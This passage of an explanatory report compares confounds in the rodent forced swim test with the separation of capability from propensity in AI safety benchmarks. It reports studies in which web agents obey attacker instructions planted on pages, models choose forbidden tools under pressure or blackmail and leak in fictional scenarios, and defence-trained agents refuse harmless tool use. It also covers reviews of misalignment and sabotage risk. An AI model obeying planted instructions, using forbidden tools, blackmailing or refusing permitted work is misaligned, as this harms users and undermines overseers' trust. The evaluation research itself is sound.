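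*ApoE Isoform-Dependent Effects on Extinction of Contextual Fear Memory* (2025) found the reverse in mice carrying human versions of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Among the 33 mice that took both tests on consecutive days, activity and immobility had a correlation of +0.37, so the more active mice tended to float more. Each mouse had previously been in one of two fear experiments, and the two groups differed in both activity and immobility, which may explain the correlation.

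The control still has some use, because a drug can change movement in both settings, as amphetamine does, even if untreated animals' natural differences in one do not predict their differences in the other. But the studies do not support converting a given rise in open field activity into a given number of seconds of immobility, and an equivalence margin depends on that conversion.

Some influences on immobility exist only in water. Chen, Faas and colleagues (2015), in *Novel insights into the behavioral analysis of mice*, compared ordinary mice with mice that had only one working copy of a gene for a brain receptor. The mutants floated for 59% of the scored time and the ordinary mice for 30%, which many researchers would read as a depression-like effect of the mutation. But the mutants also floated at a flatter angle, with less of the body under water, so Chen and colleagues suspected that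 they were simply more buoyant.

To test whether buoyancy affects how long mice float, Chen and colleagues rubbed mild soap solution into the fur on the rear third of some mice, which reduced the air trapped there. Those mice floated for 25% of the time, compared with 47% for mice rubbed with water. In another experiment, they replaced the water with a 0.5% soap solution halfway through the swim. Immobility fell from 56% to zero because the mice could no longer float and had to keep swimming. The usual scoring would count this drop as a very strong antidepressant effect. An open field test could not reveal the problem, because buoyancy doesn't affect a mouse walking on a dry floor.

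Because the swim test is stressful, an intervention can also change behaviour there without changing it in the open field. De Kloet and Molendijk describe an experiment in which switching off certain dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain made animals more immobile in the swim test but did not change their general locomotion. A drug that activated these cells might reduce immobility without affecting locomotion in the open field. Whether to call that an antidepressant effect depends on what immobility in the swim test indicates.

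### Despair, learning or saving energy

Hawkins and colleagues agreed with Porsolt that the swim test was a useful drug screen, but they rejected his view that a floating rat has despaired. They recorded how rats switched between swimming, climbing, diving, shaking their heads and floating, and concluded that floating was an adaptive response "without the energy expenditure required in swimming". On the second day, the rats soon floated as much as they had by the end of the first. They also defecated less, a sign of less fear. Hawkins and colleagues suggested the rats were calmer because someone had rescued them the day before.

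According to de Kloet and Molendijk, Porsolt replied that immobility did reflect lowered mood and despair. He conceded that the procedure was "not a model for depression in the rat", but held that it captured "some aspects of depressed mood". He also cited the effect of electroconvulsive shock on immobility, but this is weak evidence for despair because the treatment disrupts memory as well as relieving depression. The rats could equally have learned to float on the first day and then forgotten.

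Other researchers have developed that explanation. De Kloet and Molendijk describe experiments in which rats given antidepressants after the first swim floated less the next day, as if the drugs had interfered with storing what they had learned. Anisomycin, which blocks the protein production that lasting memories need, had a similar effect. However, a drug given after the first swim might still be acting during the second. Molendijk and de Kloet also attribute the interference to tricyclics, an older group of antidepressants, and not to SSRIs. Experiments with stress hormones also support the learning account. Rats without adrenal glands floated normally in the first swim but did not retain the response a day later, unless they received a replacement hormone within an hour of the first swim.

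Parra and colleagues looked for learning by putting mice back in the water after different intervals. After up to 18 days, the mice were less active than in their first swim. After 21 or 24 days the difference was no longer significant, which they interpreted as forgetting. Mice given physostigmine, a drug that strengthens acetylcholine signals, just after the first swim were still less active 24 days later. But scopolamine, a drug known to impair memory, had no effect. The claim about forgetting also rests partly on non-significant results in groups of 15, although unpublished repeats in the same laboratory gave similar results. Mice usually swim only once in drug screening, so memory of an earlier swim cannot explain their immobility there, though they could still learn during the six-minute test.

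Further findings count against the despair interpretation. Molendijk and de Kloet report that offering rats a way out during the second swim did not make them float less, and that floating rats sank less readily than swimming ones. De Kloet and Molendijk add that rats that exercise float more, although exercise relieves depression in people. The energy-saving and learning explanations are compatible, since a rat may learn that floating takes less energy and still keeps it alive. Despair is hard to rule out entirely because rats cannot report what they feel. Rosas-Sánchez and colleagues list other interpretations from the literature, including anxiety and a general slowing of movement and thought.

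This dispute limits what even a perfect locomotor control could achieve. An experimenter who knew M exactly would still have only a remainder:

R = ΔI − M

R includes every effect on immobility except that of general movement. A drug might change R by improving mood, impairing memory, altering how the animal copes with stress or making its fur less buoyant. Researchers need separate evidence to call R antidepressant action, mainly that the drugs that change R go on to help patients. Similarly, after AI safety evaluators use a capability baseline to remove the effect of competence from a safety score, they need further evidence that the rest is propensity.

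### Predictive record and official standing

The forced swim test has a fairly good record with drugs already in use. NC3Rs accepts that it detects a wide variety of existing antidepressants, mostly those that act on serotonin or noradrenaline. In the pilot review by Ramos-Hryb and colleagues, 88% of 34 experiments with such drugs included a significant result for immobility. The true rate is probably lower, because the review also found signs that negative results go unpublished.

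The swim test's record for new kinds of drug is much weaker. NC3Rs reports that several candidates reduced immobility but then showed no effect in clinical trials. It also says that nobody has proved that the test can detect treatments that work differently from the older drugs. It is hard to calculate an accuracy rate from these failures, because an antidepressant trial can miss a real effect. Laboratories also seldom give patients compounds that failed the swim test, so few false negatives would be discovered.

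Even a fairly accurate screen can produce mostly false positives when effective drugs are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 compounds are real antidepressants, and that the swim test detects 18 of them but also gives a positive result for 196 of the other 980 (these figures are invented). Only 18 of the 214 positives, or 8%, are real. If an activity test then removed half the false positives, 18 of 116 would be real, or 16%. If it also removed two real antidepressants that raise activity, as bupropion does, 16 of 114 would be real, or 14%. The control would improve the screen considerably, but most of the remaining candidates would still fail.

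A more doubtful objection is that a single dose can reduce a rodent's immobility within an hour, while most antidepressants take weeks to help patients. NC3Rs replies that single doses also change how healthy volunteers process emotional information, so a test of immediate effects could still have some value.

Official bodies distinguish between using the test to screen drugs and using it to measure depression. The UK's Animals in Science Committee issued advice in 2023 after reviewing 18 project licences and questionnaires from researchers and others. NC3Rs responded in September 2024, welcoming the call to look for alternatives for both purposes. It called using the test as a model of depression "indefensible". It also said no regulation requires the test for developing a medicine, although the results may support a compound's entry into clinical trials.

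The forced swim test is often used to identify a depression-like state in animals. From random samples of about 4,300 papers, de Kloet and Molendijk estimated that 2,020 used it this way and 1,980 used it to look for antidepressant effects. The risk in identifying such a state is that a physical difference may be mistaken for a difference in mood, as buoyancy could have been in Chen and colleagues' mutant mice.

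NC3Rs favours tests of cognitive bias, among other alternatives to the forced swim test. An animal learns that a high tone means a reward and a low tone means something unpleasant, or no reward. The experimenter then plays tones in between and records which outcome the animal seems to expect. Depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events negatively, and an antidepressant should shift the animal's responses towards the reward. The method has detected both conventional antidepressants and the fast-acting antidepressant ketamine, and has distinguished between them. The score depends on which response the animal chooses, so a drug that only made the animal more active would be less likely to look like an antidepressant.

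## When does an AI agent look safe only because it fails?

If an evaluation counts only completed harm, an agent that tries to do harm but cannot complete it will look safe. An agent that tries to delete someone's files but clicks the wrong button gets the same score as one that refused. Like a sedated rat, such an agent does less of everything, but its failures improve its score.

Suppose an evaluator gives two agents 100 harmful tasks each (these figures are invented). The reckless agent attempts 80 and finishes 5% of those, so it completes four. The cautious agent attempts five and finishes 80% of those, so it also completes four. In general,

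H = a × c

where H is the share of tasks that end in completed harm, a is the attempt rate (the share of tasks the agent tries to carry out instead of refusing) and c is the completion rate (the share of attempted tasks it finishes). If the safety score is the share of tasks that end without completed harm, both agents score 96%.

Now suppose that an upgrade lets both agents finish 90% of what they attempt. The reckless agent completes 72 harmful tasks and its safety score drops 68 points to 28%, although it is no more willing to do harm than before. The cautious agent completes four or five, and its score drops by about half a point. The same upgrade affects the two scores differently because willingness and competence multiply in this kind of test, so the sum ΔS = P + C is only an approximation.

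### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured attempts and completions separately for web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. In prompt injection, a stranger plants an instruction on a web page in the hope that the agent will obey it instead of the user. The harmful propensity here is a tendency to obey such instructions, which doesn't require the agent to have any goal of its own.

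The tests ran on private copies of GitLab, a site for sharing program code, and of a discussion forum similar to Reddit. A user asked the agent to do something easy, such as comment on a post. The attacker could post and comment like any other member but could not alter the site's pages. Evtimov and colleagues wrote 21 goals for the attacker, including deleting the user's project, changing the email address on the account and posting an insult. They paired each goal with two user requests and planted the instruction in two ways, making 84 tests per agent.

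Evtimov and colleagues measured attempts by having a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether the planted instruction had diverted the agent from the user's request. They measured completions with a program that checked whether the site had ended up in the state the attacker wanted. They also recorded how often the agent did what the user had asked, since an agent that stopped work immediately would otherwise appear perfectly secure.

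The tests covered several models with different scaffolds. Some setups added a warning not to obey instructions found on web pages. The o1 and GPT-4o-mini setups below relied instead on the models' training to prioritise a user's instructions over text from a web page.

| Agent | Began to follow the planted instruction | Achieved the attacker's goal | Did what the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
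| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with warning | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, with warning | 51.2% | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with warning | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |

A test that counted only completed attacks would give the GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o agents in the last two rows the same perfect score. But GPT-4o ignored most of the planted instructions and completed nearly all of its users' requests. GPT-4o-mini began to follow more than half of the planted instructions and failed to complete them, just as it failed at most of its users' requests.

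To find out why attacks stalled, Evtimov and colleagues hand-labelled a GPT-4o agent's actions on one user request paired with each of the 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the planted instruction served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's request, but often it became confused and clicked on something irrelevant, even while its written reasoning indicated that it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. The researchers call this "security through incompetence".

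The reverse happens when a more capable model runs in a similar scaffold. GPT-4o-mini began 45 of the 84 attacks and finished none. The o1 agent began 72 and finished 14, about 19% of those it began. If o1 had been no more likely than GPT-4o-mini to start following planted instructions, it would have begun 45 attacks and, at the same completion rate, finished about nine. Most of the gap in completed attacks would therefore remain.

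A count of completed attacks can also hide a change in propensity. When Evtimov and colleagues moved the instructions describing the o1 agent's tools from one type of message to another, the number of attacks it began fell from 72 to 49, but the number it completed fell only from 14 to 13.

General web skill does not fully explain which agents finished the attacks they began. On ordinary and more demanding web tasks with no attacker, o1 succeeded 21% of the time and a GPT-4o agent 19%. Yet when given no warning, that GPT-4o agent finished only one of the 27 attacks it began. Its scaffold kept no record of earlier steps, while o1's kept the last three pages it had seen, which may have helped o1 stay on the attacker's task. The figures for attempted attacks are imprecise because they depend on a language model's judgment, and because an agent may take its first step before it has read what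 the attacker wants.

Greater competence can also make an agent safer. Adding the warning cut the number of attacks that GPT-4o began from 27 to 14, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini in the same scaffold (29 and 28). An agent has to understand a warning and apply it at the right moment. An upgrade may therefore lower the attempt rate while raising the completion rate, and the safety score could move either way.

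### Longer tasks and doubtful refusals

An evaluation that counts refusals instead of completed harm can still give an agent a higher safety score for failing, if it counts giving up as refusing. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) believe they found this on harder tasks.

Eight models received 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment with 53 tools, such as web search and a terminal for running commands. The harmful tasks had three levels of length, based on how long a chain of tools they needed, and three levels of concealment, based on how well they hid their purpose. Refusals generally fell as concealment increased, but they did not fall steadily as tasks grew longer. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest.

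Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox". On their account, the agents could not plan the longest tasks, and these failures showed up as refusals. The agents appeared safer on hard tasks without being any better at recognising or rejecting harm.

Another part of the experiment fits this explanation poorly. Ma and colleagues reran the tasks and supplied the correct tool for each step, so the agent only had to fill in the details. Refusals rose for all eight models, whereas they should have dropped if failed planning had been inflating the refusal rate.

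| Model | Harmful tasks refused when choosing its own tools | Harmful tasks refused when given the right tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 40.0% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the effort of planning, which they think interferes with a model's safety behaviour. Planning could suppress refusals on most tasks, while failures look like refusals on the hardest. Alternatively, a list of the right tools might make a task's purpose more obvious. Longer tasks might also contain more clues to what the user wants, as Ma and colleagues suggest when they introduce the experiment.

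The harmless tasks offer a better check, because an agent that cannot plan a long harmful task should also struggle with a long harmless one. If its failures count as refusals, it should seem to refuse harmless tasks too. There were 20 harmless tasks at each of the same three lengths. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose its own tools, it refused two of these 60 tasks (3.3%). Even if both were among the longest, it refused only a tenth of the long harmless tasks. Unless the harmless tasks were much easier than the harmful ones, failed planning can explain little of DeepSeek's extra caution.

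Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fits the explanation better. When it chose its own tools, it refused 16.0% of harmful tasks and 19.0% of harmless ones, so its refusals had no visible connection with harm. When given the right tools, it refused 40.0% of harmful tasks and only 8.3% of harmless ones. Many of its original refusals may well have been failures. Still, it had the lowest refusal rate of the eight models, so it would not have looked safe.

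### Safety training that damages the agent

Safety training can itself make an agent fail. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) took models that other researchers had trained to resist planted instructions and compared them with versions without that training. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Each version attempted 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and messages.

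Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool results to test whether suspicious wording would disrupt the agents. Many of the trained models failed at the first step, before they could have seen any of these phrases. At that point an agent has only its general instructions and the user's request, so nothing in the environment can have caused these failures.

| Model and training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
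|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence training | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, no defence training | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Models given defence training with either StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of the tasks, compared with about 3% for the versions without that training. Meta SecAlign, a version that Meta trained, failed at the first step on only 5.2%, so defence training does not have to cause this many early failures.

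The first-step failures were of two kinds, although Li and Zhao describe them all as incompetence. Models with StruQ training mostly produced actions that the software could not read, which is a loss of capability. Models with SecAlign training mostly refused to use their tools, which is a change in propensity, though a useless one when the task is harmless. Both kinds of failure would improve a safety score that counted only completed harm.

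After SecAlign training, Mistral completed one of the 97 tasks, down from 49, and ran out of steps on the rest. Such an agent would also complete very few harmful tasks, so a test that counts completed attacks would make the training look almost perfectly effective.

A separate test suggests that the training had not made the model better at recognising attacks. Li and Zhao collected 289 attack prompts, chosen to be hard to detect from suspicious words alone. Mistral refused 12.8% of them without defence training and 6.6% after SecAlign, while Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 26.7%. The prompts were unusually difficult and did not involve a full agent task, so the training may do better against ordinary attacks. But a rise in the agent's safety score would be weak evidence of such an improvement, because the agent could hardly do anything.

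In Li and Zhao's results, "completed" apparently means only that the agent declared itself finished within ten steps, whether or not its result was right. In every row, the share of tasks completed and the share that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so no tasks are counted separately as finished in time with the wrong result. This would also help explain how Llama 3 with StruQ training could fail at the first step on 77% of tasks and still complete 80%, although the agent may have recovered on a second try in some of them.

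### A risk assessment that depends on limited capabilities

The agents in *WASP* were weak enough for their failures to be obvious, but the same reasoning supports judgments about much stronger models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's Claude models might cause a catastrophe. The part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would stop them.

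Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training against misalignment. They did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

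The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability is good evidence of safety while it lasts, because an assessor can rely on it without knowing what a model is inclined to do. If a is the chance that the model attempts a harm and c is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the risk is a × c, which cannot exceed c. An assessor who knows that the model would fail at least 95% of the time can therefore conclude that it would cause the harm in at most 5% of cases, even if it tried every time. Once the model might succeed 90% of the time, the same argument allows a risk of up to 90%. The model may still be safe, since a model that never attempts the harm is safe however capable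 it is. But the assessor then has to show that it would not try, or that something would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues found the case on those points weaker.

METR had accepted a similar argument a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion extended to future models only within a specified scope. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in that report.

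The argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability depends on tests that the model fails, so evaluators may not notice when the argument stops working. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit to the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It also made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish a limit, so METR also based that judgment on past trends and information from Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities needed for AI research are also becoming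 harder to measure.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another risk, that AI will speed up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

How long such a conclusion lasts depends on how fast capabilities improve. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).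 If the estimate is right, a capability gap that would have taken a year to close at the old pace would close in about six months, or in four to nine months across the range. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review three months after the date Anthropic's report covered.

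## Do safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability?

Some do, but scores on many safety benchmarks rise or fall with a model's general capability. Researchers usually check for this by testing many models and correlating their safety scores with a measure of capability. This can identify benchmarks that may largely measure capability, but it cannot show how much of a change in one model's score comes from a change in capability.

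### Reducing ability to one number

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large check of this sort in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. The models, now old, ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger.

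A benchmark on which models differ by 60 points would swamp one on which they differ by five, so Ren and colleagues began by standardising. From each model's score they subtracted the benchmark's average, then divided by its standard deviation. They then looked for the weighted combination of the 12 standardised scores that varied most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's standardised scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capability score is

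w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Models that do well on one ability benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number, called a capability composite, captured 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 on this composite, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and the smallest Qwen scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues oriented the results so that higher meant safer and calculated a rank correlation with the capability score. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if the safest model is also the most capable, the second safest is the second most capable and so on, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed. (Other papers write the same figures as 1 and −1.)

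| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the sort people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
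| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated more strongly with general ability than the ability benchmarks did, on average, with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general ability.

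The ETHICS result makes sense because a model has to know what people consider wrong before it can pick it out. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test instead measure what a model does. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. They found that plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures were a poor guide to its correlation. For example, AdvGLUE tests robustness by adding typos, rewordings and other misleading changes to ordinary language questions. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary questions, so the changes did not separate robustness from general ability.

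An evaluator who wants to separate propensity from competence should worry about a strong correlation with general capability, whether positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had a different concern. They were looking for benchmarks that a developer could improve just by building a more capable model, and a negative correlation means that a benchmark isn't one of these. WMDP, for example, can't be used for safetywashing, but it measures a capability almost by definition because it is a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge with the score inverted.

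### Taking accuracy out of a calibration score

A better metric can sometimes remove the confound. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If c is the model's confidence in its chosen answer and p is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, the Brier score splits into two averages:

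Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

The first part is calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, however poorly it judges its own confidence.

Suppose one model has 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right (these figures are invented). Its calibration is perfect, so its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is always 100% confident and gets 90% right. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is better (lower), at 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, because it gets more answers right.

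The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first part alone, which is 0 for the well-calibrated model and 0.10 for the overconfident one. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%. These are correlations with accuracy on one test, not with the capability score. For image classifiers, the corresponding figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Training also affected RMS calibration error, which was higher on average in chat models than in the base models developers make them from.

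The Brier score is still suitable for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy may hardly change. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will limit a metric to such comparisons once it becomes popular, because the easiest way to improve the score is to use a better model. They prefer metrics that control for general capability by design.

Few safety scores can be split into components as cleanly as the Brier score. The nearest equivalent for agents is to report attempts separately from completions, as Evtimov and colleagues did for web agents.

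### An audit of agent benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks in the 2024 study consist of questions for chatbots. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined four benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. R-Judge gives a model records of what other agents did and asks whether each record shows unsafe behaviour. The paper has results for up to 22 models per benchmark, released in 2024 and 2025, but only five for AgentDojo, which is too few for any conclusion.

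Wang and colleagues' capability composite was narrower than the 2024 one. It averaged standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so it measured knowledge and reasoning but not skill with tools. They compared it with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: a model's success at 40 simulated customer-service tasks, how often it avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and how it responded to 50 harmful requests put to it using three published jailbreak templates.

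| Outcome (higher is better or safer) | Correlation with composite, original models | Correlation with composite, larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting harmful requests | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

In the original group, models with more knowledge completed more tasks but were also more likely to blackmail or leak, so greater capability did not mean greater safety in these scenarios. The contrast between those two correlations was clear even after allowing for the small number of models.

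The correlation of −0.44 was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. When Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models, the estimate moved to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Among the new models alone, it was +0.07. For harmful requests, the larger panel gave an interval from +0.03 to +0.60, which suggests that more capable models resist somewhat better. But the intervals for the changes in both correlations include zero, so the relationships may not have changed. The larger panel is also not an independent repeat, because it contains the original 21 models.

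### A low correlation with failure built in

For each harmful task, AgentHarm's scorer calculates the share of grading criteria that the agent met. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average share from 1 to get a safety score. The scorer records refusals separately, but the safety score does not use that record, so a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe.

Of the 18 models that completed all three of the larger benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. It is a small model that answered 30.4% of GPQA questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have been too incompetent to do harm. But low general ability did not guarantee a safe score, since Mistral-Nemo got 28.0% on GPQA and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

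Llama may have refused more often than Mistral, or it may have been worse at using the tools. InjecAgent gives some support to the second explanation, because Llama produced output that the scorer could read in only 116 of its 300 tests, compared with 224 for Mistral. InjecAgent is a different benchmark, though, and a model that struggles with tools may also refuse a lot. The two models' refusal rates on the same AgentHarm tasks would largely settle the question. Across 19 models, a refusal rate that Wang and colleagues obtained from another grader correlated at 0.69 with AgentHarm safety, so refusals probably explain much of the ranking but not all.

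AgentHarm would nevertheless pass the 2024 check. For the 18 models that Wang and colleagues list, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA works out at about +0.12. This may be because weak models can score well by failing the tasks, while some strong models score well by refusing them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the highest GPQA result, scored 0.77 on AgentHarm. A rank correlation measures how consistently one score rises or falls with another, so it can miss the effect of capability on a benchmark where the weakest and strongest models both do well.

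AgentHarm seems to measure something besides knowledge. After removing what the composite could predict, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to harmful requests. The two tests use different prompts and scoring, and the resistance test needs no tools, so trouble with tools cannot easily explain the agreement. However, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, not safety in general. The correlation's interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90.

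### Correlations that depend on the metric and the models

R-Judge shows that choosing a metric for its low correlation with capability can backfire. Its usual score is F1, which combines the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that it catches. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would be right 52.7% of the time and would catch every unsafe record, for an F1 of

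2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

F1 also had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, so it looks like a test of general ability. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, had a correlation of only +0.16. Specificity would be the better choice on the 2024 criterion, even though a program that called every record harmless would have perfect specificity and never detect a dangerous agent.

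Even that +0.16 depended on which models Wang and colleagues had tested; among their first nine, it was 0.85. Specificity on R-Judge also seemed at first to trade off against safety on AgentHarm. Across seven models, the two had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were more likely to do harm. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the proportion expected from two unrelated scores.

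Eighteen models is also a small sample. Leaving out all the models from a single company changed the +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which company was left out. Models from one company share data and training methods, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated models.

### A choice between two tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep competence from affecting the result. In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, a safe one and a forbidden one that comes with an explicit warning about the harm it would cause. Since either tool would complete the task, the agent's choice should depend on propensity rather than skill.

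Every time the agent uses the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message about a fault elsewhere in the system. The agent then receives up to 12 messages that apply increasing pressure, such as a deadline or a financial loss. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, so a higher score is worse. Among 12 models, scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

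Sehwag and colleagues concluded that capability and propensity were largely decoupled, because the correlation between them was only about 0.10. But with 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to +0.64, which is consistent with no relationship or with a moderately strong one in either direction. (The caption to their chart gives the 0.10 as a correlation with propensity and the text gives it as a correlation with safety, which would reverse its meaning, but the difference hardly matters for a correlation this small.)

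They measured capability with LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Ren and colleagues had used the same ranking, under an earlier name, as a safety benchmark for alignment with human preferences, and found a correlation of 62.1% with their capability score. They warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. Using the same ranking to measure safety in one paper and capability in another illustrates this danger.

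The safe tool is also slightly harder to use than the forbidden one, because it needs inputs that the agent must often collect with other tools, while the forbidden tool needs none. An agent that is poor at gathering information might therefore choose the forbidden tool because it is simpler. This could explain part of the result for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of scenarios before any pressure began. It does not explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro well, since that model used the forbidden tool in 37.1% of scenarios, about as often as the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

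The strongest evidence in *PropensityBench* comes from testing the same model in different situations. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and in 77.8% under pressure. For OpenAI's o4-mini, giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the figure from 15.8% to 59.3%, though the tool's function and the warning stayed the same. Differences in general ability can't explain either change, because each comparison involves a single model. But spotting the danger without a clue in the name may take some skill, so the effect of renaming may not reflect propensity alone.

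Knowing the rule made surprisingly little difference to whether models followed it. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average, so nearly all of them would have scored very well on a questionnaire.

### Faithful reasoning and correct answers

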